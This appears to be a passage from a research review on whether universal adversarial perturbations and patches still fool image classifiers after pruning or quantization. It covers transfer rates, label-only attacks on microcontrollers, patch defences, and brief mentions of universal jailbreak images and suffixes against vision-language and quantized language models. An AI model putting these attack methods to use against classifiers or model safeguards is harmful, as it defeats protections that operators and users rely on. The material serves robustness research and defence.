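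Adversarial examples made on moderately pruned networks still worked on the original network, but those made on extremely sparse networks, which had also lost much of their clean accuracy, did not. According to the paper's conclusion, attacks from heavily pruned networks do work on the original, but this contradicts its results section. Attacks made on the original were marginally less effective against networks pruned to just enough weights to keep their accuracy. Quantization to 4 bits gave slight protection, but the researchers still considered transfer a hazard.

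Fine-tuning lasted 300 epochs for CifarNet and 350 for LeNet5, with an initial learning rate of 0.01. Even after this much training, the compressed networks remained similar enough to the original for attacks to transfer. The table compares these results with those of the other studies.

| Study and method | Origin of the compressed networks | Attacks | Transfer to or from the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
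| Matachana and colleagues, post-training pruning | fine-tuned from the full network | universal | as harmful as a white-box attack |
| Matachana and colleagues, SFP | trained separately | universal | about half as harmful on CIFAR-10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, pruning and quantization | fine-tuned from the full network | input-specific | mostly intact, except at extreme sparsity |
| Bernhard and colleagues, quantization | trained separately | input-specific | poor for most attacks |
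| Shrestha and Großmann, quantization | trained separately | universal and input-specific | poor |

Perturbations transfer well in both rows where the compressed network inherited its weights from the original, and less well in the three where it did not. The type of compression is a weaker predictor, since both groups include pruning and quantization. A network that keeps most of the original's weights also keeps much of the function they compute, so the two networks' gradients should stay fairly well aligned. Each network pruned after training started out identical to the original outside the one pruned block.

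The quantized networks of Matachana and colleagues fit this pattern less well. The researchers rounded the weights during training but do not state whether training began from the full network's weights. If it began from random weights, training the networks separately was not enough to stop the full network's UAP from working on the quantized ones.

Shared weights do not guarantee transfer either. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021), input-specific attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred poorly between subnetworks that kept different shares of the weights of a single randomly initialized ResNet-18. Those weights were random, whereas a network compressed from a trained original inherits weights that already work together as a classifier. The subnetworks were also chosen for their robustness, which may itself reduce transfer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,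 attacks transferred less successfully between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones.

### Transfer between two uncompressed networks

To separate the effects of compression and retraining, researchers would need to train two uncompressed networks of the same architecture from different random seeds and test whether a UAP from one works on the other. If the UAP keeps its full strength, the weaker transfer with SFP is probably due to pruning. If it also loses half its strength, retraining alone could explain the weaker transfer. None of the compression studies with UAPs reports this test, and it is hard to find elsewhere for a single architecture.

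Zhao and colleagues trained two uncompressed versions of each network from different random starts and attacked them with DeepFool, an input-specific attack. Only 7% of the adversarial examples transferred between the LeNet5 networks, while 60% transferred between the CifarNet networks. Retraining from a different random start can therefore block many attacks even without compression, which supports the view that inherited weights helped the attacks transfer in the rest of their study.

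Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, found that whether a perturbation made on one network works on another depends on the attack. They used the same architecture and dataset as the UAP study, training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds to a similar clean accuracy of 93.3%. They then measured the share of successful adversarial examples that also fooled a second network. The table gives the results for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, with Euclidean perturbation lengths for pixel values between 0 and 1.

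| Attack | Average length of the perturbation | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (PGD), ε = 8/255 | 1.41 | 89.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, no added confidence | 0.18 | 3.9% |

DeepFool and the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack stop just past the source network's decision boundary. The second network's boundary is in a slightly different place, and that network usually still classifies the image correctly. PGD keeps raising the loss after the source network misclassifies the image, which leaves a margin for such differences. The high-confidence version of the Carlini-Wagner attack also pushes the image further into the wrong class.

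A UAP computed with the gradient method is more like PGD than DeepFool, since it also aims for a high loss, and at ε = 10 its length on a CIFAR-10 image can reach 2.17. If UAPs transferred as well as PGD does, they would lose only about a tenth of their successes to separate training, and the halving with SFP would be evidence of an effect of pruning, or of whatever lowered that network's accuracy. But PGD makes a separate perturbation for each image, which can push that image far beyond the boundary. A UAP uses a single pattern for all images and can't push them as far, so the same loss of alignment could make it fail on many more of them.

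The nearest comparisons for UAPs are between uncompressed networks of different architectures, and their results disagree. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trained a generator to produce UAPs for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. These UAPs caused an error rate of 61.2% on ResNet-101, only 5.4% lower than on VGG-19 itself. A UAP can thus be almost as effective on a separately trained network with a different architecture, so the halving with SFP looks large by comparison.

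A loss of about half when a UAP is transferred is within the range that researchers have seen between uncompressed networks. In the ImageNet results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, UAPs transferred among VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 had between 51% and 69% of the fooling rate of the target's own UAP. The comparison is imperfect because these networks differ in design as well as training, and the fooling rate is not the same measure as the evasion rate.

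*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their initial weights, then used two as sources and the other 100 as targets. A much smaller version of this experiment would be enough for a proper control in compression studies. It would involve training several full ResNet-18 networks and several SFP networks from different seeds, making a UAP from each, and testing it on all the others. Adding SFP networks that start from a trained full network would show whether inherited weights restore transfer when the pruning method stays the same.

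## Do universal patches survive quantization?

An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous pattern that an attacker places on an image. Like a UAP, a single patch can work across many images. Patches made on a full-precision network usually keep working on quantized versions of it, even at 2 bits, though some succeed less than half as often. The main evidence comes from three papers by one team, and their figures do not always agree.

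### How a patch differs from a UAP

A UAP adds a little to every pixel. A patch replaces the pixels in one region and leaves the rest alone:

x_adv = x ⊙ (1 − M) + P ⊙ M

The mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, P holds the patch, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The patch can take any legal pixel values. A 6 × 6 patch covers only 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change the image more than a UAP does, as measured by Euclidean length. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a UAP with ε = 10 (on the 0–255 scale) has a length of at most 2.17, while the patch can change 108 values by up to 1 each, for a length of up to 10.4.

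The difference is even larger for a single filter. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer covers 27 pixel values. If its weights have an average magnitude of m, the UAP can shift its weighted sum by about 1.1m, while the patch can shift it by up to 27m.

Attackers train a patch over many images and vary its position so that it doesn't depend on one image or one spot. The patch is universal only if they then use the same one on every test image. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) state in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* that they do this for one of their three attacks. The table also includes PatchAttack, which they added in later work.

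| Attack | How it makes the patch | Same patch on all test images? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Adversarial Patch (GAP) | trains it under random shifts, rotations and changes of scale | yes, in the targeted tests |
| LAVAN | trains it on randomly chosen images and positions | probably, but not stated |
| Deformable Patch Representation (DPR) | changes its shape as well as its pixels | not stated |
| PatchAttack | adapts it without access to the network's gradients | not stated, probably not |

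### Success from 32 bits down to 2

Guesmi and colleagues made patches on full-precision networks and tested them on versions of the same architectures quantized to 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. They used ResNet, VGG and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and ResNet, Inception-v3 and the vision transformer Swin-S on ImageNet. Most of the quantized networks had quantization-aware training.

The researchers do not define their success rate, but it seems to be the share of correct answers that a patch makes wrong. A later paper, *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026), lists a network with 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 54.86% on patched ones. The network thus loses 35.6% of its clean accuracy, which matches the success rate given elsewhere in that paper. In the targeted GAP tests, success means that the network assigns the image to one chosen class.

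The table gives results from the 2024 study, in percent.

| Attack, network and dataset | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAN, ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| LAVAN, VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| LAVAN, Inception-v3, ImageNet | 89.1 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.7 |
| DPR, ResNet-34, ImageNet | 83.5 | 59.3 | 55.8 | 49.9 |
| Targeted GAP, ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 58.3 |
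| Targeted GAP, ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| Targeted GAP, VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 95.8 | 39.7 | 48.7 | 40.7 |
| Targeted GAP, VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 95.7 | 52.0 | 48.9 | 64.2 |

The decline was modest for LAVAN on CIFAR-10, but at 2 bits the ImageNet networks resisted about 40% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, which is more than the modest decline Guesmi and colleagues describe. The patches known to be universal lost the most. Their average success rate fell from 90% at 32 bits to 50% at 8 bits and stayed near that level, at 53%, with 2 bits.

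*TriQDef*, a later paper by Guesmi and colleagues, lists some of the 2024 study's GAP success rates in a different order. The 2024 study reports 52.0%, 48.9% and 64.2% for VGG-19 at 8, 4 and 2 bits, while *TriQDef* reports 64.2%, 52.0% and 48.9% for VGG-16, so that success falls steadily as the bit width decreases. *TriQDef* does not explain the change. In both papers, most of the loss in attack success occurs between 32 and 8 bits, where rounding errors are small, so coarse rounding is unlikely to be the main cause.

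Separate training may explain some of the loss at 8 bits, but patches also lost success on quantized networks that kept the original's trained weights. LAVAN's success on Swin-S fell from 91.8% to 62.1% when the researchers rounded the finished network to 8 bits without retraining it. Dynamic quantization, which rounds a trained network while it runs, reduced GAP's success from 84.4% to 82.4% on ResNet-56 but from 95.8% to 41.8% on VGG-16. Quantized networks that inherit their weights can therefore differ greatly in how well they preserve a patch's effect.

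The study also tested the targeted GAP patches on other uncompressed networks, a comparison that most work on UAPs and compression lacks. A patch made for ResNet-56 succeeded on 22.5% of images with a full-precision ResNet-20, compared with 47.9% on the 2-bit ResNet-56. Across eight pairs of full-precision networks, success ranged from 19% to 69%. Changing the architecture can therefore weaken a universal patch at least as much as severe quantization does. LAVAN patches transferred much better, with 77% to 85% success between full-precision architectures.

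Patches made on quantized networks also worked on full-precision ones. A LAVAN patch made on a 4-bit network had a success rate of 89.9% on a full-precision network, and a larger one made on a 2-bit network had 91.2%. By contrast, the UAPs that Matachana and colleagues made on quantized networks had limited effect on full-precision ones.

None of the three papers clearly compares a transferred patch with one computed directly on the same low-bit network. The drop from 87% to 74% on ResNet-20 could therefore be due to imperfect transfer, and an attacker with access to the quantized network might do better.

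### Do strong local features explain it?

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the patches' survival to strong local features. They fed clean and altered images to networks with 32, 8, 4 and 2 bits and compared the activations in the first three convolutional layers. The patch produced a bright region at its position at every bit width. PGD produced faint, scattered changes that were weaker in the 2-bit network.

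This account is plausible, since rounding is less likely to erase a large shift in a filter's output. Larger patches also lost a little less of their effectiveness. On ResNet-56, reducing precision from 32 to 2 bits lowered the success rate from 86.4% to 73.1% for a 6 × 6 patch, and from 95.6% to 84.9% for a 12 × 12 patch. At 2 bits, moving the small patch by 18 pixels in each direction or rotating it by 30 degrees reduced its success rate by only about three points, so its effect did not depend on exact alignment with the network's filters.

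But any bright patch should produce strong activations in early layers, whether or not it changes the network's prediction. The researchers report no test with a random patch of the same size, which would show how much of the activation is specific to an adversarial pattern.

Their gradient evidence is weaker. For patches, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the full-precision and quantized networks was 0.28 at 8 bits but 0.10 at 2 bits, compared with 0.08 for PGD at 2 bits. Such a small difference can hardly explain why patches would transfer much better. In *TriQDef*, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the full-precision network and those of its 5-, 4- and 2-bit versions was even lower, at 0.05 or 0.06.

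Guesmi and colleagues therefore propose that the gradients share a visual structure that the ordinary cosine misses. They measure it in two ways:

- Edge overlap is the number of edge pixels that two gradient maps share, divided by the number that appear in either. It was between 0.14 and 0.20.
- The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records how strongly edges run in each direction in each small cell of a map. The cosine between the HOG lists of two networks was between 0.80 and 0.82.

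The HOG result is weaker evidence than it looks because HOG entries are never negative, which raises the cosine even for unrelated maps. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. The measured values also barely changed from one pair of bit widths to another. Edge overlap is more informative. If each map marks 15% of its pixels as edges, chance alone gives an overlap of about 0.08, so the gradients probably share some structure, though not much.

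Quantization can leave the direction of a network's gradients almost unchanged. *AERIAL* (2026) tested small perturbations on networks that classify electrical brain signals and found a cosine of 0.998 between the full-precision and 8-bit gradients. Perturbations made at one precision were almost as effective at the other. The low cosines in the patch studies may therefore come from differences in training as well as from rounding, although the brain-signal networks are too different from image classifiers to settle this.

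### Training networks to resist patches

The team also developed three defences. The first, Quantization-Aware Defense Training (QADT), is part of the 2024 study. It trains the network on both clean and patched images, varies the patches' size, position, rotation and intensity, and rounds the patches to the bit widths that the finished network might use. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a 10 × 10 LAVAN patch from 87.3% to 21.3% at 32 bits and from 57.5% to 10.7% at 8 bits. The 57.5% for the undefended 8-bit network is suspiciously low, because a smaller LAVAN patch succeeded 83.7% of the time on the same architecture elsewhere in the study.

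The second defence, QADT-R, comes from *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*. It generates training patches inside the quantized network, picks a random bit width for each training step, and adds noise to the gradients.

TriQDef uses a single set of weights for all bit widths, with a separate quantizer for each. Its training loss is

L_total = L_clean + L_adv + 0.8 · L_features + 0.5 · L_gradients

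The first two terms penalize wrong answers on clean and patched images. The other two penalize similarity between early activations and between input gradients at different bit widths, using smooth versions of edge overlap and HOG. This is meant to prevent a patch made at one bit width from exploiting the same weakness at another.

Without a defence, LAVAN's success rate against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 was 86.4% at 32 bits and 73.1% at 2 bits. The table gives the rates after training. "New" patches have a size, position or bit width that was not used in training. Ordinary patch training uses patched images without special treatment of bit widths.

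| Defence | 32 bits, familiar patches | 32 bits, new patches | 2 bits, familiar patches | 2 bits, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch training | 51.4% | 77.2% | 39.7% | 65.3% |
| QADT-R | 28.5% | 30.1% | 19.3% | 21.0% |
| TriQDef | 32.4% | 35.6% | 26.2% | 27.3% |

Both newer defences handle unfamiliar patches much better than ordinary patch training does. On ImageNet, familiar patches succeeded against a 2-bit ResNet-34 52.3% of the time without a defence, 21.8% with QADT-R and 28.5% with TriQDef. Clean accuracy at 2 bits on CIFAR-10 fell by only about three points with QADT-R and just over two with TriQDef. Patches succeed less often against QADT-R than against TriQDef on both datasets, but Guesmi and colleagues leave QADT-R out of their comparison. When they removed TriQDef's penalty on similar features, LAVAN's success rate on the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network rose from 26.2%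 to 55.9%, whereas removing the gradient penalty raised it only to 37.6%.

Errors in the papers make the exact figures unreliable. In the main QADT-R results on CIFAR-10, attack success falls from 28.5% at 32 bits to 19.3% at 2 bits, but in a test of the defence's components on the same dataset, it rises from 24.8% to 31.3%. *TriQDef* reports the same figures for ordinary patch training on ImageNet, 53.4% and 37.1%, as both attack success and accuracy under attack, although one should fall as the other rises.

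A more basic weakness is that none of the three defences has been tested in published work against an attacker who knows the defence and optimizes a patch through the defended network. Guesmi and colleagues describe a way to generate patches across several bit widths for such "adaptive" settings, but give no separate results for it. PatchAttack, their most demanding test, does not use the network's gradients. Using adaptive attacks, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences that had already undergone tests meant to be adaptive. TriQDef aims to stop patches from transferring between bit widths, but an attacker who extracts the 2-bit network from a device can optimize a patch on it directly.

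### Do patches contradict the results for small perturbations?

The patch results are compatible with the weak transfer of small perturbations across bit widths, partly because small perturbations sometimes transfer well. Matachana and colleagues found that a UAP from a full CIFAR-10 network caused error rates of at least 67% on its 2- to 4-bit versions. The targeted GAP patches had success rates of 41% to 64% at 4 and 2 bits. These figures show no clear advantage for patches, but they do not rank the two kinds of attack, because forcing a chosen class is harder than causing any error. Input-specific perturbations can also transfer well. In *Breaking TinyML*, those made on copies of a quantized network were equally effective on 8-bit hardware and full-precision networks, although another comparison in the paper found a weaker effect at full precision.

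The size of the perturbation explains part of the difference. When Guesmi and colleagues attacked ResNet-56 with PGD, quantized versions kept more accuracy than the full-precision network at perturbation budgets of about 3 to 5, but at a budget of about 10, accuracy fell to almost zero at every bit width. Strong perturbations made on ResNet-56 also sharply lowered the accuracy of all versions of ResNet-20. PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image, so these results are indirect evidence about UAPs.

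Total size is unlikely to be the only cause, however. The UAPs that Shrestha and Großmann used on CIFAR-10 transferred poorly, even though their L2 norm could reach 5.5, about the same as that of a 6 × 6 patch that changes each of its values by half the pixel range. Concentrating the change in one place may help a patch survive, but the two teams also used different networks, quantization schemes and attack methods. A direct test would be to make a UAP and a patch with equal L2 norms on one full-precision network and try both on the same quantized copies.

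## Do the findings hold for other data, architectures and hardware?

Some of the findings hold elsewhere, but most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers using input-specific attacks have found gradient masking in quantized networks on several other datasets and on microcontrollers. Almost no one has tested UAPs on compressed transformers or networks trained on ImageNet.

### Why do CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ?

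At the same perturbation budget, UAPs caused many more errors on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. Two apparent benefits of compression also appeared mainly on CIFAR-10: the resistance of quantized networks and the lower success of targeted attacks after soft filter pruning (SFP). Both datasets have ten classes and images of the same size, so class count and image size cannot explain these differences.

Matachana and colleagues first suggest that UAPs are more limited on SVHN because its digits vary much less than the objects in CIFAR-10, which have many shapes and colours. The results of targeted attacks fit this explanation poorly. The full network's targeted success rate averaged 55% on CIFAR-10, and the figures published for SVHN imply an average between 54% and 65%. If a UAP makes the network label 67% of images as a digit that makes up a tenth of the test set, the network must mislabel at least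 57% of the images, so UAPs can do serious damage on SVHN too.

Matachana and colleagues also report that higher clean accuracy correlates with a lower universal evasion rate (UER). Two datasets are too few to establish this, because any other difference between them would correlate with UER just as well. Two of the pruned networks provide a better test because their clean accuracy is nearly the same on both datasets. PP3 has 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and 93.6% on SVHN, and PP4 has 94.1% on both. Matachana and colleagues describe the SVHN networks as having a lower UER at every perturbation budget and name no exceptions. If that includes PP3 and PP4, clean accuracy does not explain why their UER is lower on SVHN.

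Their third explanation is that cutout can hide a whole digit and so push the network towards unusual features. But the network still learned the digits with cutout, as SFP scored 97.1% on SVHN with it and 96.8% without it. Cutout also cannot explain why SFP alone lowered targeted success for most CIFAR-10 classes but slightly raised it on SVHN.

The length of training also differed between the datasets, which the researchers do not discuss. They reduced the learning rate after 80 and 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, but after 10 and 15 on SVHN. Longer training can make a network's outputs more extreme, and saturated outputs are a known cause of gradient masking. This might explain why masking appeared only on CIFAR-10, but nobody seems to have tested it. A fair comparison would match the training schedules and add more datasets.

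Matachana and colleagues caution that SVHN networks may be no more robust than CIFAR-10 networks to input-specific attacks. Bernhard and colleagues' results in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* suggest that SVHN networks are more robust to these attacks too. Adversarial examples made on a 3-bit network by repeated small gradient steps left a full-precision network with 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58% on SVHN. These were transfer attacks, so the higher accuracy on SVHN may only mean that the examples transferred less well between networks.

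### Microcontrollers

Matachana and colleagues tested networks quantized to 2 to 4 bits, whereas TensorFlow Lite Micro, a program that runs neural networks on microcontrollers, supports 8-bit and 16-bit networks. Two studies have attacked such 8-bit networks, but neither used a universal attack.

In *Breaking TinyML*, published in June 2026, the attacker sees only the label that the device outputs. The attack has three steps:

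1. Send the device 50,000 images and record its labels, which takes between half an hour and 3.4 hours for CIFAR-10, depending on the chip.
2. Train a full-precision substitute network on these labels. The substitutes agreed with their targets on 79% to 84% of images.
3. Compute adversarial examples on the substitute and show them to the device.

The researchers attacked a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet that detects whether a photograph contains a person. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with a perturbation budget of 8 on 1,000 test images. The table gives each network's accuracy.

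| Task and precision | Clean images | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 85.3% | 38.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 bits | 84.8% | 40.2% | 51.1% |
| Person detection, 8 bits | 86.1% | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| Person detection, 32 bits | 86.5% | 74.4% | 75.5% |

Precision made little difference. The largest gap under attack was 2.2 points, or about 22 images. The differences in person detection were small and went in opposite directions for the two attacks, and the researchers attribute them to randomness in the attacks. They still describe their method as specific to quantized hardware, based on a comparison with other attacks that work much better at full precision, but the table doesn't support that description.

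*Breaking TinyML* warns of reusable stickers and printed patterns in its introduction, but its experiments use a new perturbation for each image. An attacker could use the same substitute model to compute a UAP, though its success on the device would have to be tested separately.

Person detection also shows why UERs from different tasks are hard to compare. The practical ceiling on the UER is 90% with ten equally common classes but 50% with two. To exceed 50%, a single pattern would have to make the model both miss people and detect them in empty scenes.

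The other microcontroller study, *David and Goliath*, covers CIFAR-10, person detection and coffee plant diseases. Costa and Pinto rounded trained networks to 8 or 16 bits without retraining them. Their ten attacks included the gradient-free Square Attack. The table gives the accuracy after the version of this attack that limits the change to each pixel value.

| Dataset | 32-bit network, attacked directly | 8-bit network, attacked directly | 8-bit network, examples made on the 32-bit network |
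|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Person detection | 37.6% | 86.0% | 67.7% |
| Coffee plants | 59.4% | 78.7% | 59.9% |

On all three datasets, adversarial examples made on the full-precision network did more damage to the 8-bit network than a direct attack did. The same comparison showed that the search for UAPs on the quantized CIFAR-10 networks had failed. Even a gradient-free attack struggled against the 8-bit network, probably because many small changes to the input don't affect a rounded output. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients on CIFAR-10 from such changes, 88% of the entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70% at 32 bits.

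They conclude that quantization also moves images farther from the decision boundary, but their results cast doubt on this. The Boundary Attack had to move images an average Euclidean distance of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and 0.19 to fool the 32-bit one. But AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, produced examples on the 32-bit network that reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8% at an average distance of only 0.17. Most images therefore had a misclassified point much closer than the Boundary Attack found. These examples transferred almost completely even though the measured cosine between the two networks' gradients was 0.00, so a near-zero cosine doesn't guarantee protection against transferred attacks.

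### Deeper networks and retraining

*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) compares five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. The tests ran on a graphics processor, not on edge devices, and used seven input-specific attacks on images from Office-31, a collection of office objects in 31 classes.

Filter pruning seemed to help some networks and harm others. The table shows average accuracy under the stronger version of the seven attacks, for pruning rates near 50%. It also lists the initial learning rate for retraining each pruned network. The researchers had trained all the unpruned networks at 0.0001.

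| Network | Parameters removed | Learning rate after pruning | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60% | 0.001 | 22.3% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 47% | 0.001 | 26.5% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 45% | 0.001 | 30.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 53% | 0.0001 | 22.2% | 16.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 0.0001 | 32.9% | 22.5% |

The researchers retrained only the three networks that became more robust at the higher learning rate. Depth explains the pattern less well, since ResNet-101 became more robust and ResNet-50 became less robust. The learning rate may not be the whole cause, because ResNet-50's robustness rose by almost ten points when pruning removed only 10% of its parameters. But without unpruned networks retrained at the same rates for comparison, the gains are not evidence that pruning makes networks more robust.

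Quantization to 8 bits again seemed to defeat gradient-based attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 88.6% to 14.2%, and to zero at a higher strength, while the 8-bit version kept 87.9% at both strengths. Shen and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, and their software could not compute gradients through the quantized networks. Quantization had mixed effects against random black and white pixels, which need no gradients. At the higher strength, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 31.7% to 44.8% but lowered ResNet-152's from 65.1% to 58.7%.

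The study also examined a change in the type of image, which affects how to interpret a UER in practice. A ResNet-50 trained on product photographs from Amazon mislabelled 31% of webcam images without any attack. After pruning removed about half of its parameters, it mislabelled 47%. In a UAP test on such images, the error rates of the original and pruned models would therefore differ by 16 points before the UAP was applied.

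### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called tokens, and combines information from all of them. Token pruning can speed it up by adding a small network that drops the least useful tokens for each image. This reduces computation but, unlike the filter pruning in Matachana and colleagues' study, does not shrink the stored network.

*Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (Parekh, Shukla and Shah, 2022) appears to report the only UAP tests on compressed transformers, using versions of DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet. Token pruning reduced the computation per image from 4.6 billion operations to between 1.9 and 2.9 billion. The pruned networks were more sensitive to attack than the original. Attacks made on the original transferred well to them, but less well as pruning became heavier. Another version, which shares weights between layers and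 learns from a larger network, was more robust than the original.

Matachana and colleagues found little change after pruning, but these results suggest that their finding may not extend to token pruning. However, Parekh and colleagues give no perturbation budget and report no repeated runs. They also conclude that heavy pruning makes attacks less effective, which seems to contradict the greater sensitivity of the pruned networks, unless they are referring only to transferred attacks.

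They did not test UAPs on 8-bit transformers because their software could not pass gradients through the quantized networks. Instead, they tested rotations and shifts, black and white pixels, and random noise, and found the quantized networks more vulnerable than the originals. They could still have tested whether a UAP computed on the original DeiT transfers to the 8-bit version, since this requires no gradients from the 8-bit version.

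The closest test of a universal pattern on a quantized transformer uses a patch. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, rounding a trained Swin-S to 8 bits reduced the success rate of the Google Adversarial Patch from 85.3% to 59.8%. A comparison would be harder with fewer bits, because errors caused by quantization alone also count toward UER. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) reports that four small transformers lost about 12 to 17 points of clean accuracy at 4 bits, which would raise their UER by the same amount before any attack.

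Token pruning also gives attackers a new target, the computation it saves. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) describes SlowFormer, a universal patch that makes the network keep tokens it would otherwise drop. With one pruning method, the patch raised the computation from 3.7 to 4.6 billion operations, which cancelled the entire saving. With two others, it cancelled 60% and 40% of the saving. Accuracy fell by more than 76% in all three cases. The survey doesn't compare these results with an unpruned transformer under the same patch, so it is unclear whether pruning made the accuracy loss worse. *QuantAttack* (2023) similarly exploits dynamic quantization in vision transformers.

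### ImageNet networks and vision-language models

No one seems to have tested small universal perturbations on quantized ImageNet networks, but input-specific attacks provide partial evidence. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) found that a network with very few bits can be a better source for transfer attacks across architectures. Its method fine-tunes a quantized ResNet-34 to work at several bit widths, then computes the attack on it. Against other quantized networks, this beat the best earlier attack by 2.6 to 31.1 percentage points. The result agrees with Shrestha and Großmann's finding that a 1-bit network was the best source of UAPs, and suggests that quantized networks need not produce UAPs as weak as those from Matachana and colleagues' networks.

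Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a newer target. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) optimizes one image to produce harmful answers to many different prompts. The paper uses "quantization" to mean rounding the pixels when the attacker saves the image, not compressing the model. *LAMP* (2026) extends universal attacks to tasks with several images, and *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to combined changes of image and text. For text alone, *Jagged Robustness* (2026) examines whether a single suffix can defeat the safeguards of a 4-bit language model but not those of the original.

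The table lists combinations for which no published test seems to exist as of October 2026, with the closest available evidence.

| Missing test | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| UAPs on quantized ImageNet networks | universal patches carried over from full-precision networks |
| UAPs on quantized vision transformers | a universal patch on an 8-bit Swin-S |
| UAPs on transformers with pruned weights | Parekh and colleagues' UAPs on token-pruned DeiT |
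| UAPs on microcontrollers | input-specific attacks on 8-bit devices, and Shrestha and Großmann's UAPs on 8-bit networks |
| One universal image on a quantized vision-language model | universal images tested across prompts and models |
| UAPs on a network both pruned and quantized | separate tests of pruning and quantization |

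## What could explain the differences?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why UAPs survive some kinds of compression better than others, but have tested few of them on compressed networks. The best evidence concerns how a network distributes its weights. UAPs work better when a few units or directions dominate a layer. The other explanations each fit some results and conflict with others.

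| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| UAPs act through units that most images activate | removing rarely active units barely weakens a UAP | none that recorded activations |
| UAPs follow directions that a layer amplifies for many images | compression matters only if it changes those directions | UAPs on networks trained to concentrate their weights |
| Pruning during training produces different features | UAPs transfer poorly, but each network stays vulnerable to its own | transfer results only |
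| Perturbations grow from layer to layer until rounding magnifies them | quantization helps at small budgets and hurts at larger ones | input-specific attacks only |
| UAPs are strong features in their own right | UAPs survive compression that preserves accuracy | none on compressed networks |
| UAPs disturb a sparse representation that networks share | UAPs transfer even between separately trained networks | none on compressed networks |

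### Units that most images activate

Matachana and colleagues found that UAPs worked about equally well on the full network and on networks with post-training pruning, which removes the least active units. They infer that UAPs act through combinations of units that ordinary images commonly activate. However, they did not record activations, and the weights that the pruned networks inherited from the full network could also explain the result.

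Pruning rarely active units might barely change a UAP's average effect but still stop the attack on some images. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it may be active on only some images. Suppose a UAP acts through three such units, active on 90%, 80% and 5% of images, and each lowers the correct class's margin by 1 when active. The margin falls by an average of 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.05 = 1.75, and pruning the rarely active unit reduces this only to 1.70. But on an image that activates all three units, pruning reduces the fall from 3 to 2. If that image had a margin of 2.5, the attack would succeed before pruning and fail afterwards.

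A single rarely active unit affects few images, so the difference between input-specific and universal attacks matters only when there are many such units. With 100 units that are each active on 5% of images, an average image activates five. An input-specific attack can target those five, while a UAP would have to target all 100. Pruning rarely active units should therefore weaken input-specific attacks more than universal ones. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no published experiment appears to test it.

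The prediction could be wrong because post-training pruning ranks units by their average activation rather than by how often they are active. A unit that outputs 20 on 5% of images averages 1.0, and one that outputs 1 on 90% of images averages 0.9, so pruning would remove the commonly active unit first. The prediction could also be wrong because a UAP can activate units that are inactive on clean images. A direct test would remove rarely active units from one copy of the network and the same number of commonly active units from another, without fine-tuning, and try the same UAP and the same input-specific attack on each copy.

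The size of a filter's weights also limits how much a UAP can change the filter's output. The largest possible change is the budget times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, ranked the first-layer filters of three ImageNet networks by this sum and removed the UAP's effect from the outputs of the top half. On 1,000 images, accuracy rose from 10% to 56% for CaffeNet, from 25% to 68% for GoogLeNet and from 25% to 67% for VGG-16. All three networks came within two points of their clean accuracy, although the UAP still affected the other half of the filters.

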